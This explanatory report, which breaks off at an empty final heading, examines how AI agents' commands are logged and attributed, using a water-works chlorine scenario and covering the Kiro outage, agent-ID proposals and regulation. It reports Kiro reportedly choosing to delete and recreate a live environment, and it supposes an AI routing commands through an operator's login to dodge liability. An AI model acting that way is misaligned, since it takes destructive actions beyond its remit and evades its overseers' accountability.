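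People often start sharing a login with an agent as a shortcut. Suppose an engineer logs in to the SCADA server from a terminal, then starts an agent in the same terminal to tidy up the alarm settings. The agent's commands reach the server through the engineer's session, so the server records them as the engineer's. The sharing normally ends when the engineer logs out.

A personal token lasts longer. If the agent has to run overnight, the engineer can create a token under their own account and paste it into the agent's settings. The token keeps working after the engineer goes home, and perhaps after they leave the company.

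The works may also have a service account, which is meant for programs. If a backup script, a reporting database and a contractor's diagnostic tool already share it, staff can add the agent in a minute. The log then doesn't identify any person, and staff can't disable the account after a bad dose without also stopping the backups.

### The same dose in three logs

The SCADA server might record the 02:14 change in any of these ways, depending on how the agent logged in:

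```
Shared login:
02:14:07  user=operator-17  via=API  chlorine 1.2 -> 1.8

Delegated token:
02:14:07  user=operator-17  actor=maintenance-agent  via=API  chlorine 1.2 -> 1.8

Agent's own identity:
02:14:07  user=maintenance-agent  via=API  chlorine 1.2 -> 1.8
```

An investigator could learn the following from each entry:

| Question | Shared login | Delegated token | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
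| Who sent the command? | The operator or any software with the login | The agent | The agent |
| Whose authority did it use? | The operator's | The operator's, through the agent | The agent's own |
| Did somebody ask for it? | Unknown | The operator had let the agent act for them, but may not have asked for 1.8 | Unknown; the agent's schedule or task list may show |
| What should staff switch off? | The operator's login and every token made from it | The agent's permission to act for the operator | The agent's account |

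With a shared login, "via=API" suggests that the agent sent the command but doesn't prove it, because the operator may also run scripts. The investigator has to look for a matching output in the harness's log, or find out which computer sent the request. If the works has deleted those records, it may be impossible to tell who changed the dose.

A delegated token, such as one from Token Exchange, gives the most complete record of who was behind a command, provided the server logs the whole token. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* describes a token whose "sub" claim identifies the agent and whose "onBehalfOf" claim identifies the user. Token Exchange does the reverse, with the user in "sub" and the agent in "act". A server that logged only "sub" would therefore attribute the same delegated command to the agent under the AWS scheme and to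 the user under Token Exchange.

Some commands have no user behind them. AWS recommends that agents working alone use only their own identity, and that agents working for somebody also carry that person's details. At the works, an agent would run a nightly check under its own identity alone, and would add the operator's details when acting on the operator's request.

An entry under "operator-17" with no actor suggests that a person sent the command, but only if the agent has no old copy of the operator's token.

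### How many organisations share logins

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports how their organisations' agents typically appear when they act. The answers overlap because one organisation may use several methods:

| How the agent appears | Share of organisations |
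|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

In the survey's detailed results, 68% of organisations could not tell agents' actions from people's "very clearly", which may include organisations that can usually tell. The figure is most often quoted as 68% being unable to tell the two apart. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), omits the word "very".

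Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The respondents also described company IT in general, so their answers are weak evidence about control rooms. Still, the answers suggest why people take shortcuts. Half of the respondents said that setting up and maintaining a typical agent's login takes a day or more of work, including 7% who said it takes more than ten days. A third didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed.

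Wording affects the figures for tracing too. In Baron's results, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's actions to their context or to whoever started them. Strata's *CSA Survey Report 2026* (2026), which summarises another of the alliance's surveys, reports that only 28% of organisations can trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. An organisation that can trace agents in its cloud systems but not in its plant could truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

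Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Still Logging In as Humans* describes a much larger dataset from Okta, which provides login services. It covers sign-ons to more than 100 AI products at over 20,000 organisations from June 2022 to June 2026. Okta researcher Fei Liu says that organisations rely heavily on service accounts and unchanging API keys to authorise agents, and sometimes on shared human logins. Kiteworks, which sells a competing remedy, gives no percentage for any of these methods. The sign-on counts show how fast companies have adopted AI products, but not how many agents use a person's login, because an agent's sign-on with that login looks like the person's own.

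Liu also says that an organisation will "completely lose" its audit trail when an agent inherits a human's login. This is an overstatement if the harness keeps its own log, but it is about right for an investigator who has only the SCADA server's entry.

### The Kiro outage

A dispute over an outage at Amazon in December 2025 shows what can happen when an agent works with a person's permissions. On 20 February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change a system that customers used. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension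 of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed the second person's approval that was normally required.

Amazon replied the same day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions. It traced the problem to a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying that the staff member had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI's involvement was a "coincidence". Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting.

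The accounts also differ on whether there was a second outage. The Financial Times reported one involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*). Most other coverage relied on the same Financial Times article, so it adds little independent confirmation.

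The two sides agree about more of the December outage than their language suggests. Both describe permissions that were too broad, and Amazon did not deny that Kiro made the change. The engineer's role allowed the deletion, and Kiro reportedly chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage by hand. But if Kiro had used a narrower role of its own, the deletion would probably have failed even with the engineer's role misconfigured.

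Neither account includes the log entries, so it isn't clear whether AWS's records attributed the deletion to Kiro or the engineer. People inside Amazon apparently knew Kiro was involved, because colleagues remembered it or had written it down. At a water works, an investigator might have only the log entry for operator 17.

AWS has since required a second person to review access to live systems. Its customer guidance now lists reusing a person's credentials for an agent as a mistake.

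### Blaming the agent, and blaming the operator

Suppose the operator mistypes a dose and later says the agent must have sent it. If the agent had the operator's token, nobody can use the log to refute this. The operator might escape blame for the mistake, and the works might waste days looking for a fault in an agent that never sent the command.

The works can also shift the blame to the operator. If the agent raised the dose while the operator was asleep, a manager can point to the log entry "user=operator-17" and start disciplinary proceedings. The operator then has to prove that they did not send the command. The works or its contractor probably holds the evidence that could clear the operator, such as the harness's log, the network records and the control-room door records. A fair procedure would preserve these records as soon as anyone disputed an entry, and let the operator see them.

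An organisation may have a commercial reason to attribute an outage to a person rather than an agent. GeekWire points out that Amazon sells agents to its customers, which makes reports of outages caused by AI especially unwelcome. That is a reason to want the log to check Amazon's account against, though it doesn't show that the account is wrong.

A separate login would not settle every such dispute. In March 2026, Amazon responded to reports about outages in its online shop by saying that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice which a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It called this a user error whose cause was "unrelated to AI". Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that, according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference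 before a meeting about the outages. If the engineer made the change personally, a log entry under the engineer's name would have been correct, but investigators would also have needed a record of the advice to see the tool's part in it.

Few organisations say they would hold the user responsible for an agent's unintended action. Baron reports that 28% of respondents named security or IT teams, 25% developers, and 18% business or product owners. Only 6% named the user who had started the agent, and 15% were unsure. The respondents worked in IT and security themselves, and they were describing general practice rather than a particular incident.

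### What the electricity grid's rules require

Mandatory rules already cover shared accounts on the North American electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the US the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They apply to grid control centres where an agent might one day open a breaker, but not to the water works.

NERC's *CIP-007-6*, the standard on managing system security, allows shared accounts. Among other things, and depending on how important a system is to the grid, a utility must:

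- list the default and generic types of account that remain in use
- identify the individuals who have authorised access to each shared account
- authenticate people who log in interactively, where the equipment can do so
- log successful and failed logins, and at the most important sites keep those logs for at least 90 days.

An older version, which TIBCO's *CIP-007* reproduces, also required an audit trail of how people used shared accounts. The current list of individuals shows who could have used an account, but not who did. The minimum log doesn't show this either, because it covers logins and malicious code but not individual commands. If an engineer logs in at 18:00 and an agent works in the same session all night, the log may contain one login and nothing about the agent.

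The rules also fit AI agents awkwardly. NERC describes eight types of account, including a "system account" that runs services and no users can access. An agent could run under such an account, but anyone who can give the agent instructions has a kind of indirect access to it. An engineer could also give an agent a shared password without changing the list of authorised individuals. NERC explains that inappropriately sharing a password does not violate this requirement, although it may well break others. A utility could therefore have a correct list and still not know that software was using the account.

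Other NERC rules assume that whoever has access is a person. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-004-8* (2024) refers to a process to ensure that individuals with authorised electronic access have had a personnel risk assessment within the last seven years. Nobody can do that kind of background check on an agent, so a utility would have to decide whether to vet the agent's supplier, the employee who runs it or both.

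FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved new versions of 11 standards in March, including CIP-007 and CIP-004. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives their effective date as 1 April 2028, though utilities can adopt them earlier. The new versions are mainly meant to let utilities run several virtual computers on shared hardware.

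Utilities can currently apply for an exception when a device can't technically meet a requirement. Under the new versions, a utility that can demonstrate the limitation may choose an equally effective alternative itself, which matters for old equipment. FERC worried that this would weaken oversight, so it told NERC to set criteria for the exception, require utilities to report their use of it, and send FERC an anonymized annual summary. In a separate order, FERC (2026) approved a standard that adds authentication of remote users at less critical grid sites.

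### Who is legally responsible

In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for someone else, called the "principal". In the US, a company is generally liable for harm its employees cause while doing their jobs, and for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising them. The employee can be liable too. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court can't order it to pay damages.

If an overdose made people ill, they would therefore probably sue the works, whether the operator or the maintenance agent had set the dose. The log would matter more if the works then tried to recover any damages it paid from the agent's supplier, because the supplier could answer that the log entry lists operator 17. A prosecutor considering charges against the operator would also need to know who sent the command.

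Legal scholars disagree about how far the law should look beyond people. Jack Balkin argues that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among people when AI systems cause injuries. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl would leave responsibility with humans and the companies that deploy agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib agree in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that the law must find the responsible humans, but think this will not be enough.

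They call the link from an AI's action to a human "thin identity". In their opening story, set in 2030, a man taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up his internet connection. The app's agent starts 17 copies of itself and brings in models from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

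A shared login links every command to a named person, but not necessarily to the humans "most able to control" the AI, whom Arbel and colleagues want the law to find. If a contractor pasted operator 17's token into the agent's settings, the log attributes the agent's commands to operator 17, who may have no control over the agent at all.

"Thick identity" means identifying each AI agent as a separate actor with stable goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Wal-Mart can't watch every employee all the time, so it would be perverse if the law could punish only the company. They argue that it will also be perverse if the law can punish only the users of AI agents, who can't predict or check every decision their agents make.

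### A company run by AI

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that AIs would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AIs. An act would legally count as the A-corp's only if the A-corp's certificate was presented.

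The certificate would provide thin identity by leading to the owner, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop from incentives. An AI needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold those resources. Its managers would therefore share the certificate only with AIs whose goals matched theirs. Damages would reduce what the A-corp could spend, giving its managers a reason to avoid causing harm. A-corps that managed their certificates badly would lose money and eventually fail.

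If a supplier runs copies of one agent at 40 water works, investigators need to know whether to treat them as one actor or 40. The proposal could answer this, because copies that worked for the same A-corp would count as part of one legal actor with one owner.

Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would help prevent wrongdoing. They don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and suggest governments could enforce the system by controlling access to US markets and computing power.

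The idea is harder to apply to physical equipment than to business deals. A court can refuse to recognise a contract that lacks the certificate, but it can't undo a dose of chlorine. To avoid liability, an AI could leave out the certificate and send the command through the operator's login. The works would have to make its SCADA server refuse agents' commands that lack certificates, and stop agents from using people's logins. The proposal therefore depends on a separation of credentials that many organisations lack.

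The incentive argument is also a theory about how future AIs will behave. A maintenance agent that does one narrow job and owns nothing has little to lose from a fine, so a reliable link to the people who chose, configured and supervised it would probably be enough.

### Separating the logins

The works can reduce the problem without waiting for new law. AWS sets out eight steps for its cloud customers, from finding shared roles to naming each agent's sessions. It places detailed logging sixth. A plant has reason to start with logging, because cancelling an account that a forgotten program needs could stop equipment. A sensible order for the works would be:

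1. Record which people, programs and computers use each account that can change equipment. Keep recording for long enough to catch monthly jobs.
2. Give each agent its own account, with only the permissions it needs and a name that begins with "agent-". AWS also recommends tags that mark an account as an agent's, but warns that some log entries omit them, so the name is the safer guide.
3. Move the agent to its new account while staff watch. Then cancel its old tokens and change any password it has used, so that it can't go back to the operator's login.
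4. Block agents from people's accounts. AWS customers can set a rule across the whole organisation that stops an agent from taking on a human operator's role. The works could accept operators' logins only from the HMI workstations, and give engineers' scripts accounts of their own.
5. Where an agent acts at somebody's request, add that person to its token and log both identities.
6. Separate the people who share accounts. This may have to wait for new equipment, because some older devices don't support individual accounts.

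In Baron's survey, the most common ways to contain an agent were to disable its identity or cancel its session tokens, each at 49%. Either step is safer once the agent has its own account.

### What should stay shared in an emergency

Some access should remain shared. If contaminated water arrives and the login server has failed, whoever is on duty must be able to raise the chlorine. NERC warns utilities that removing an account can harm reliability, and that locking one after too many wrong passwords could keep staff from an essential task. For equipment that can't authenticate users, NERC accepts physical site security if the utility can record who was inside and when. Its revised personnel rules also recognise that in some emergencies a utility can't require background checks before letting first responders in.

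Besides leaving the manual controls at the pump without a login, the works could have one emergency account for the whole shift. Staff could keep its password in a sealed envelope in the control room and change it after each use. Any use of the account would set off an alarm. Whoever opened the envelope would write their name and the time in a paper log, which staff could compare with the door records.

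No agent should have access to the emergency account. The works could make it usable only from one console that no agent can operate, and keep the password out of every file that an agent can read. An entry under that account would then show that somebody in the control room had acted, though the works might need the paper log to find out who.

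## Whether marking should be required, and what governments and standards bodies propose

The water works can give its own maintenance agent a separate account without a law. It has less control over a contractor's agent that uses an engineer's login, and a grid operator has even less control over the software that households use to run their batteries. A legal duty to declare that an agent is an AI would cover those agents too. Supporters say that anyone dealing with an agent needs to know what it is and who is responsible for it. Opponents reply that an agent is its user's tool, and that compulsory labels would mainly help companies track people and shut out competitors.

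The two sides are often arguing about different duties. For the 02:14 change from 1.2 to 1.8 mg/L, a law could require any of these:

| Duty | What the SCADA server would learn | What the works could do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare that the sender is an AI agent | "AI agent" | Apply the narrower dose limits it sets for agents | Some systems will refuse every agent |
| Identify the particular agent | "The contractor's maintenance agent, copy 12" | Suspend that copy and warn others who run the same agent | Outsiders can link the agent's activities |
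| Identify the person behind it | "Acting for operator 17" | Question the operator | Outsiders learn who the person is and what they do |

### The case for agent IDs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance and incident history. The ID consists of a unique string, called the identifier, and attributes, which can be any useful information about the agent. The identifier refers to a single "instance", roughly one chat session with one user, because two copies of the same system can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them.

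An ID for the maintenance agent might look like this:

```
identifier:   maintenance-agent-v3 : night-shift-0212
deployer:     the contractor, with an emergency number
system card:  test results and known weaknesses
incidents:    reports about this version from other works
ancestor:     planning-agent-v2 : night-shift-0212
user:         operator 17 (visible only to investigators)
```

A signature would show only which key the agent used. With the ID, the SCADA server could also look up the incident reports before accepting the command. If this version had recently misread tickets elsewhere, the server could ask the operator to confirm 1.8.

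In one of their scenarios, an agent malfunctions while using many online services. Each service can cancel the agent's token, but the agent can keep using the others. If the agent presents the same ID everywhere, the services can all report it to the company that runs it, which can shut it down. A contractor running copies of one agent at 40 water works would benefit from such reports if the works could reach someone at the contractor in the middle of the night.

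In another scenario from Chan and colleagues, an agent creates sub-agents to make scam phone calls, and the police find the person who started it by following the "ancestor" entries in the IDs. They concede that the police might find the same person by tracing network addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

They would not use IDs everywhere, but would start where AI systems can directly affect the world, such as large financial transactions and services for contacting people. They say it may be right to attach the user's identity only where the stakes are high, and their example is a company whose AI system deals with critical infrastructure. A command to change the chlorine level in a town's water would therefore be among the strongest candidates for all three duties in the table.

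Governments could place the duty on whoever receives the command. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring highly consequential services to obtain an ID from any AI system they deal with. Inspecting a water works and its accounts is much easier than finding every agent that might contact it. For services in general, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and would still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a cap on their requests. A cap would do little to protect a water works, because a single command can change the chemical dose.

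IDs could also harm innocent people. If an attacker attaches another person's ID to their own agent, investigators may accuse the ID's owner, who may not have the expertise to show what went wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation. The works already faces this problem with its log entries for operator 17.

A follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), still lists as open research questions where to require IDs and when they should be traceable to the user. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it is too early to judge whether such schemes will be effective or practical at scale. It says difficulties are likely with cost, existing systems and people trying to evade the checks.

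### The argument that an agent is its user's tool

The AI company Perplexity argued the opposite in a dispute with Amazon. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. In a statement that SNEOS (2025) reposted, Perplexity wrote: "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you." Perplexity argued that the assistant visits a website with the user's credentials, permissions and rights, so the site has no right to treat people differently because of the AI they chose.

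In an October letter, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and openly identify its agents in the Amazon store. Browsers normally identify themselves with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. The AI Agent Index found no published description of Comet's string but cites outside reports that it is the same as Chrome's.

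Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* defends letting AI agents identify themselves as ordinary browsers. Many sites switch off features for browsers they don't recognise, so browser makers have long imitated one another. Chrome's user-agent string includes the words "Mozilla" and "Safari", and the smaller browser Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's string. The post also warns that if a site's terms can force an agent to identify itself, they could also forbid ad blockers and force browsers to disclose that they have one.

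Amazon replies that businesses that buy on a customer's behalf usually deal openly with the seller. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes Amazon's comparison with food delivery apps and the restaurants they take orders for. Amazon's complaint also argues that a malicious page could hijack the assistant through prompt injection and use it inside a customer's account. Amazon says it needs to know which visitors are agents to protect its customers.

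### Where Amazon v. Perplexity stands

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. The case has gone back and forth since then:

- In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the Amazon store. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, put the order on hold that month, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.
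- On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order.
- On 10 September, it rejected a further request from Amazon, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).
- On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now leans on contract law more than hacking law.

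The August decision depended on how Comet works, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. The browser runs on the user's computer and fetches Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. It added that the CFAA is about access by a person and that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool.

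The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" in the CFAA and to how this assistant interacts with Amazon. It did not give agents a right to stay anonymous, and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. In *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the Knight First Amendment Institute, which had urged the judges to read the law narrowly, welcomes the decision.

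By the same reasoning, if an agent on operator 17's workstation used the operator's login, operator 17 would count as having accessed the SCADA server. That might settle a hacking claim, but it wouldn't show who chose 1.8. The decision may also make agents harder to recognise. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents use. A company that follows this advice will run its agent through the user's browser, where the agent's requests look most like the user's own.

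Calling the agent a tool doesn't always identify who controls it. Amazon's lawyer told the appeals court that the shopping would stop without a connection to Perplexity, so Perplexity must be taking part. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, so the agent would work without the connection. But the post concedes that a company could send its browser instructions the user never asked for, and the traffic would still come from the user's computer.

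The argument is weaker in a control room than in a shop, because a shopper spends their own money, while an operator changes the town's water under authority that belongs to the waterworks. The waterworks may attach conditions to that authority, such as forbidding agents to use the login. A household with a battery is closer to the shopper because it owns the battery. It may reasonably ask why the grid operator needs to know whether a person or an app decided to charge it.

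### Tracking people through their agents

An ID that contains no name can still identify somebody. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could reveal its user, and that services could track an ID across sites, as advertisers do with cookies. A record of when the household's agent charges the battery might show when people are at home. The company that runs the agent may also keep a list matching users to IDs, which hackers could steal or a government could demand.

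More detailed IDs increase this risk. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could include the agent's standing instructions, which would help the works spot a tampered agent but might also contain private information. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a related danger, in which an agent that works across several parts of somebody's life carries information into a setting where it doesn't belong. Chan and colleagues also fear that services will rank users by the information attached to their agents and unfairly turn some away.

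An agent ID for a home battery could avoid some of this tracking as a personhood credential does, by using a different pseudonym for each service. The grid operator could then suspend a misbehaving agent without learning what else the household used it for.

A plant has little reason to hide its own agent's identity from its own systems. The privacy concern is for the staff who appear in the records, so the plant could let the SCADA server check that the agent acts for a current staff member and let only investigators see which one.

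### Gatekeepers and blocked agents

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, fears that large companies will use their control over access to stop competition. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined, supported Perplexity in the appeal. EFF points out that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which covers only products sold on Amazon, while Comet can compare shops. Airlines have used the CFAA against fare-comparison sites, and EFF cites an estimate that weakening them cost travellers $7.3 billion a year.

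EFF also worries about tools unrelated to shopping. In 2020 Facebook threatened the small company behind the Friendly browser, which changed how Facebook's pages looked. If website owners could ban any software that alters their pages, they could ban password managers and the screen readers that blind people use.

Constantin reports that in September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, without having won in court, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that anything a user shares goes into secure storage, and that the agent can use it without seeing it. Amazon also complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. The first two complaints are about security and the third is about who controls what the customer sees.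 A compulsory label would help Amazon act on either concern.

A label can also leave honest agents worse off than dishonest ones. In Wang and colleagues' test, the only agent Cloudflare fully blocked was the one it lists as verified. Developers then have a reason to leave the label off, which leaves sites with agents they can't recognise. A duty to declare would therefore work better if services were also barred from refusing an agent merely for declaring itself. Website owners would object that they should be free to turn agents away, and operators of safety systems plainly should be.

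A similar dispute could arise over industrial software. Suppose the vendor of the works' SCADA system also sells a maintenance agent. If the system accepts only agents with IDs the vendor issues, the vendor can keep out its rivals. The works could avoid that by insisting, when it buys the system, that its own staff decide which agents to register.

Small organisations that run their own agents might also struggle to get IDs. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt as a model for a service that issues agent IDs. Let's Encrypt automated how website owners get the certificates behind secure connections. Chan and colleagues warn that without such an issuer, people could lose access to services or have to use a large provider's agent.

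### China's identity system for agents

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that tries to keep agents accountable without exposing their users. An agent proves that a verified person or organisation stands behind it, but the services it uses don't learn who. The July paper reports that the system was built and due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026, so it includes no results from actual use. Three of its four authors work for organisations that take part in the system.

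An individual would register an agent like this:

1. The person proves who they are to the Ministry of Public Security, which checks their face. They do this once, however many agents they run.
2. The ministry sends the State Information Center, a government institution, a reference number for that person but no name. Any other service that uses the ministry's check gets a different number for the same person.
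3. The person installs the center's connecting software beside the agent and registers the agent's public key.
4. The center issues the agent a credential stating that a verified person or organisation stands behind it.
5. When a service demands it, the agent uses the credential to produce a fresh proof for each call. The service checks the proof and keeps it.

No single organisation has the whole record:

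| Organisation | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | Which person has which reference number | Which agents the person runs |
| State Information Center | Which agents belong to which reference number | Who the person is |
| The service that the agent calls | That a verified person or organisation stands behind the agent | Which one |

To trace an agent, a legal authority must make the center give up the reference number, then make the ministry match it to a name. He and his colleagues call this "split-knowledge binding". They acknowledge that the protection comes from keeping the two agencies apart, with no mathematical barrier, so a state that compels both can identify anyone. Another design would divide a cryptographic key among several organisations, and enough of them would have to cooperate to trace an agent. They accept that this would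 resist abuse better, but expect it to be hard to run nationally, and the state would probably appoint the key-holders anyway.

For He and colleagues, the choice between designs depends on whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. If companies are the greater threat, it makes sense to hide names from companies and leave them with the state. If the state is the greater threat, people should hold their own credentials. They say nobody should deploy a system like theirs where courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing, but they don't say whether China meets that condition.

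He and his colleagues think such a system is needed because a court must have someone to hold responsible. They argue that watching an agent closely, giving it a public reputation and limiting what it can do are all useful, but that only a reliable way to trace the harmful act to a specific person or company has legal force. This argument is persuasive about compensation but a poor guide to what a water works should buy first, since a lawsuit can't stop an overdose the way a second chlorine analyser can.

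The system would also lose some detail the works needs. Sub-agents that share a parent's connecting software also share its key, so if the planning agent had started the maintenance agent, nobody could tell from the signatures which of them sent 1.8. The works would also have to wait for a legal authority before learning whose agent had changed the dose. It would do better with its own registry for agents on its own network.

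According to He and colleagues, no Chinese law requires an agent to register, though more users will have to register if more services demand the credential. China's compulsory labelling rules, in force since September 2025, apply to AI-generated text, images, sound and video, so they don't cover a command to a pump.

### NIST's unfinished project

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) describes a possible NIST project on agents' identities. NIST's cybersecurity centre would build an example system from products already on sale, then publish a guide to what it learned. The paper is a draft that asks for comments and imposes no duties.

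NIST's questions cover much of what the works needs to know. NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware. It asks how to link an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to approve an action. It also asks how to make agents log their actions and intentions so that nobody can tamper with the log, and how to ensure non-repudiation "and binding back to human authorization". For the chlorine command, a valid answer to the last question would have to include the operator's permission as well as show which agent signed.

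The paper lists OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol among the standards that NIST might use. It also lists two that would be new to the works. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM) automates creating and deleting accounts, so it could remove the agent's account when the contractor's contract ends. Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) lets an organisation change permissions in response to events, so the works could narrow the agent's dose limits as soon as a contamination alarm sounds.

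Booth and colleagues would limit the first phase to agents inside an organisation, because the organisation has more control over them and the systems they use. Their suggested uses are office work, cybersecurity and software development. None involves physical equipment, and the list of standards includes no industrial protocol. The project would also leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. That excludes the household's battery agent and perhaps a contractor's agent, depending on whether the works trusts the contractor.

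Comments on the concept paper closed on 2 April. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post written with Galluzzo, that AI agents need a strong identity foundation. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference talk, reports more than 600 formal responses but still describes the project as "planned", nine months after the concept paper.

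NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which asked the public in January 2026 how to secure AI agents. In February it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. Anything the initiative produces will be voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

### What the EU's AI Act would require

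The EU's AI Act is the one measure here that combines binding duties with water supply. It treats an AI system as high-risk if somebody intends it as a safety component in managing or operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, critical digital infrastructure or road traffic. For high-risk systems, the Act requires:

- automatic logs throughout the system's life, detailed enough to trace how it worked
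- a design that lets people oversee the system, override its output and stop it
- trained and competent people to do that overseeing
- that whoever uses the system keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, the duties for uses such as water supply would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest.

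Whether the maintenance agent counts as a safety component is debatable. In the Act, the term refers to systems that directly protect infrastructure or people's health and safety, such as one that monitors water pressure. An agent that shuts off the chlorine when it reaches a dangerous level would fit that description well, but one that adjusts the dose to save money might not, even though it could do more damage.

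The logging duty also requires little information about who sent a command. The Act specifies that the log must identify the humans who checked the result, but only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometrics. A works could therefore meet its duty by logging the agent's output in detail, without recording which operator approved 1.8.

A separate article requires the makers of AI systems that interact directly with people to inform those people that they are dealing with AI. Chan and colleagues note that this doesn't tell a person which AI system it is. The requirement is even less useful to the works, because the Act doesn't require anyone to inform a SCADA server.

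### Singapore and the United States

Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, tie that identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for somebody. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. The works could follow this by giving the maintenance agent its own account, owned by the water quality department, and adding operator 17's details whenever that operator asks for a change.

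By December 2026, the US Congress had passed no law requiring an agent to identify itself to the system it commands. Some states have narrower rules. Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to influence a sale or a vote by misleading someone online about its artificial identity. An agent that changed a water system's chlorine level through an API would not be deceiving anyone in this way. The electric grid's mandatory security rules are more relevant, but they require utilities to list the people who may use a shared account, not to determine whether an agent was using it.

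### What the standards bodies are doing

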